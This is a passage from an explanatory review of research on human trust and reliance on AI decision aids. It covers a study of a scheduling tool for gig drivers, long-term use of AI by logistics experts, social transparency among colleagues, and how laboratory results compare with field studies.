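Clinicians are rare in this research. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Ten gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise, and seven used simulated AIs. The studies averaged 309 participants, so their relevance to a bank or hospital is limited mainly by who took part rather than by sample size.

How often people should follow an AI depends on their expertise. Suppose a classifier is right 80 percent of the time and its errors are unrelated to its users' errors. When it disagrees with a novice who is right 60 percent of the time, the classifier is right in 73 percent of cases, but when it disagrees with an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, it is right in only 31 percent. A warning that makes people overrule the classifier more often would therefore tend to help the expert and harm the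 novice. In Sunny's loan-approval study, explanations influenced novices most, and experts' trust matched the quality of the two AIs better, but this is weak evidence because the study had only 15 participants.

Higher stakes could make people check advice more carefully, as bonuses did in some of the chatbot experiments. The effect of accountability is harder to predict. A loan officer who must justify every decision to her manager may study the classifier's reasons closely. If the bank requires a written report only when officers overrule the classifier, she may follow it to avoid the paperwork, or because she expects less blame for an error that the classifier also made. An experiment that pays ten cents for each correct answer doesn't reproduce either rule.

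Professionals may also have goals that are not part of the AI's task. In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. The experts sometimes overrode correct decisions by the AI to protect their colleagues' well-being. A laboratory measure would record these cases as under-reliance, even though the experts may have trusted the system's plans. In *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues make a related criticism of research on clinical AI, arguing that trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when the AI is useful to a clinician.

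### A scheduling tool for gig drivers

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) tested a decision aid on people whose income was at stake. They recruited 51 people who drove for services such as Uber and DoorDash in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston. Drivers entered when they were free and how much they wanted to work or earn. The tool then recommended hours to drive and estimated what they would earn, using average past earnings in their city.

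The researchers assigned the drivers to four versions of the tool in roughly equal numbers. All four versions showed average earnings for each hour. The first added an average for the week, and the second added an average for each day. The third added a range for each hour and for the week, from a pessimistic figure (the 10th percentile of past earnings) to an optimistic one (the 90th). The fourth showed the same ranges but worded them more cautiously, describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

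Drivers used the tool on seven days within two weeks. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 after first seeing a schedule, at the end of each day and when they finished. They received up to $40 for taking part, whether or not they followed the schedule.

| Version | Trust before use | Trust during use | Trust after use | Kept using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.59 | 32% |
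| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 3.27 | 60% |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 50% |
| Ranges, cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 59% |

The last three columns are statistical estimates for drivers who felt they had earned less than the tool predicted. The trust questions also changed between stages. The figures are therefore useful for comparing versions within a column, but not for following one version across a row.

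Before using the tool, drivers who saw ranges trusted it 0.84 points more than those who saw a weekly average (p = 0.028). Chen and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a range makes it obvious that the estimate can be wrong. By the end, the difference was −0.07 points. Researchers who ran only a single session would have seen just the first result and might have recommended ranges to build trust.

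However, the study does not prove that the advantage disappeared. Judging from the published standard errors, the final difference has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so a fairly large advantage could have remained. The first result is also uncertain, because the four versions allow six comparisons and the reported p-value would not be significant after a standard correction for testing all six.

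On the first day, drivers who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted rated their trust about 0.42 points higher than those who felt they had earned less. In the statistical model, this gap closed between the fourth and fifth days because trust rose faster among the disappointed drivers. They may have learned that one bad day did not make the tool useless. Alternatively, drivers who lost trust may have left the study, which would raise the average among those who stayed, as only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days.

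Drivers who saw daily averages or cautiously worded ranges kept using the tool more than those who saw the weekly average, but they reported no more trust in it. However, the researchers counted anyone who missed the next day's survey as having stopped relying on the tool, so they could not distinguish drivers who were tired of surveys from drivers who had rejected the tool's advice. In interviews with seven drivers, three said that the first day or two had affected how willing they were to follow the schedule for the rest of the study, which a one-hour experiment could not have recorded.

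### Months and years of use

Studies lasting more than two weeks suggest that trust does not simply rise or fall. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which people increasingly saw AI as reliable but judged its data safety and its use in academic theses separately, a distinction that a single trust score would have hidden. Such surveys have no control group, and commercial AI tools may improve between waves, so higher reliability ratings could reflect better tools, more experience or both.

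The logistics experts came to trust their planning system although they could clearly describe its faults. Inconsistency disrupted their trust, and frequent attempts to improve the system were one source of it. This makes sense if trust depends on a mental model of the system. An expert who has learned where a planner fails has to relearn this after an update, even if the new version makes fewer mistakes overall. Laboratory AIs usually stay the same or change only when the researcher wants to study the change, so most experiments don't measure this effect.

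In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Zhang found that people were particularly likely to over-rely on an AI's recommendations when decisions were difficult and after repeated interactions, and that common feature-based explanations did not effectively prevent this. Repeated interactions may have this effect because a long run of good advice makes checking seem pointless.

Using AI may also change people's own skills. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that studies of repeated use examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they can still reason well without it. It cites research by Riedl and Bogert in which chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they used AI feedback.

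This exposes a weakness in measures of appropriate reliance. Suppose a loan officer is right 85 percent of the time and her classifier 80 percent. When they disagree, the classifier is right in 41 percent of cases, so she should usually keep her own answer. If years of accepting its advice reduce her accuracy to 75 percent, the classifier will be right in 57 percent of their disagreements, and she should usually follow it. Her greater reliance would then count as appropriate, even though she needs the classifier more only because her own judgment has become worse.

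### Colleagues and organizations

Some researchers in human-centered explainable AI have a more basic objection to experiments in which one person works alone with an AI. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Expanding Explainability*, argue that trust at work depends on colleagues, the organization and past experience with the system. They imagine a salesperson who studies an accurate AI's price recommendation, finds the technical explanation convincing and still loses the bid. The model lacked information she needed, such as the client's budget problems, which her colleagues might have told her about.

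They propose social transparency, which means showing who did what with the AI's earlier recommendations, when and why. A loan officer might see that a senior colleague rejected the classifier's advice on a similar applicant last month because a local factory was about to reopen. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) restates the idea for large language models and notes that it works even if the AI is a black box, because the added information is about people.

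Ehsan and colleagues tested the idea in interviews with 29 people who used, designed or developed AI systems. Participants set a price for a software product after seeing an AI recommend $100 and explain why. They then saw how three fictional colleagues had handled earlier recommendations, and set a final price. The average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10.

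These changes show that information about colleagues can strongly influence people, but not that it improves their decisions. The study had no correct price to compare against, and no control group that reconsidered without the information. The invented history also included a director who had sold below cost, which several participants took as permission to do the same. A different history might have pushed prices up.

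The interviews are better evidence of what experiments on people working alone leave out. Participants described "transitive trust", which means trusting an AI because colleagues they trust use it. Most said that their employers required them to use AI systems and that contesting the output often meant time-consuming reports. One cybersecurity worker said overruling the AI was less frightening if someone else had already done so, because they would share the blame. But the same worker warned that some employers would use visible records for surveillance.

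Transitive trust can be unwarranted. If every officer in a branch trusts the classifier because the others do, their trust will not fall when its accuracy falls. But a colleague who describes its mistakes could reveal an error pattern that one officer would take years to discover. Some participants reported trusting the AI less and themselves more after seeing the history.

Experimenters have good reason to study people apart from their colleagues and organizations, which can also affect trust. Suppose officers in one branch see explanations and trust the classifier more than officers in another branch. The cause could be the explanations, a persuasive manager, better training or easier applicants. Randomly assigning people who work alone rules out these alternatives. Interviews with the logistics experts cannot rule them out, because nobody knows how much the experts would have trusted a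 different system. Chen and colleagues note that earlier studies of AI tools in real use were also observational and did not compare several designs.

This reply justifies a causal conclusion about the situation in the experiment, but it does not show that the effect would be the same in an office where colleagues discuss the AI. If a respected colleague's opinion influences people more than any chart does, explanations that changed trust in the laboratory may have no effect there.

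Researchers can also randomize the social setting itself. They could show half of the officers their colleagues' past decisions or, since officers talk to each other, assign whole branches to different versions. The second method needs more people, because officers in the same branch tend to resemble each other. With m officers per branch and a correlation of ρ between colleagues' trust ratings, the required number grows by a factor of

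1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 officers per branch and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so almost twice as many officers are needed. This is expensive, but a large bank introducing a classifier in stages could do it.

### Where laboratory and field results agree and clash

Laboratory and field studies agree most on the importance of accuracy. Drivers trusted the scheduling tool more when their earnings seemed to match or exceed its estimates. In a laboratory study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a language model that writes plans with a conventional planning program. Trust depended most on whether the plans were correct. The language model's explanations helped people judge the plans more accurately but had little effect on their trust in the planner. The driver study is weaker evidence that accuracy causes trust, because the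 researchers did not control how well the estimates matched each driver's earnings.

The evidence on how people respond to errors is less consistent. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which managers adjusted poor forecasts more when the forecasts came from an AI than when they came from a traditional model with identical performance. The logistics experts, however, kept trusting a system they knew to be imperfect. Years of experience may have taught them which errors mattered, while a manager has little besides recent performance and the label by which to judge an unfamiliar forecast. The label may also have affected the driver study, in which the researchers deliberately avoided emphasizing that the schedules came from an AI. Drivers who thought of the tool as an AI might have reacted more strongly to a bad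 day.

Field studies also differ in how quickly people learn whether advice was good. The drivers could compare their earnings with the estimate every evening, much like participants in an experiment with immediate feedback. A loan officer doesn't get feedback that quickly, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The drivers' two weeks may therefore be more like a laboratory session than like two weeks at a bank.
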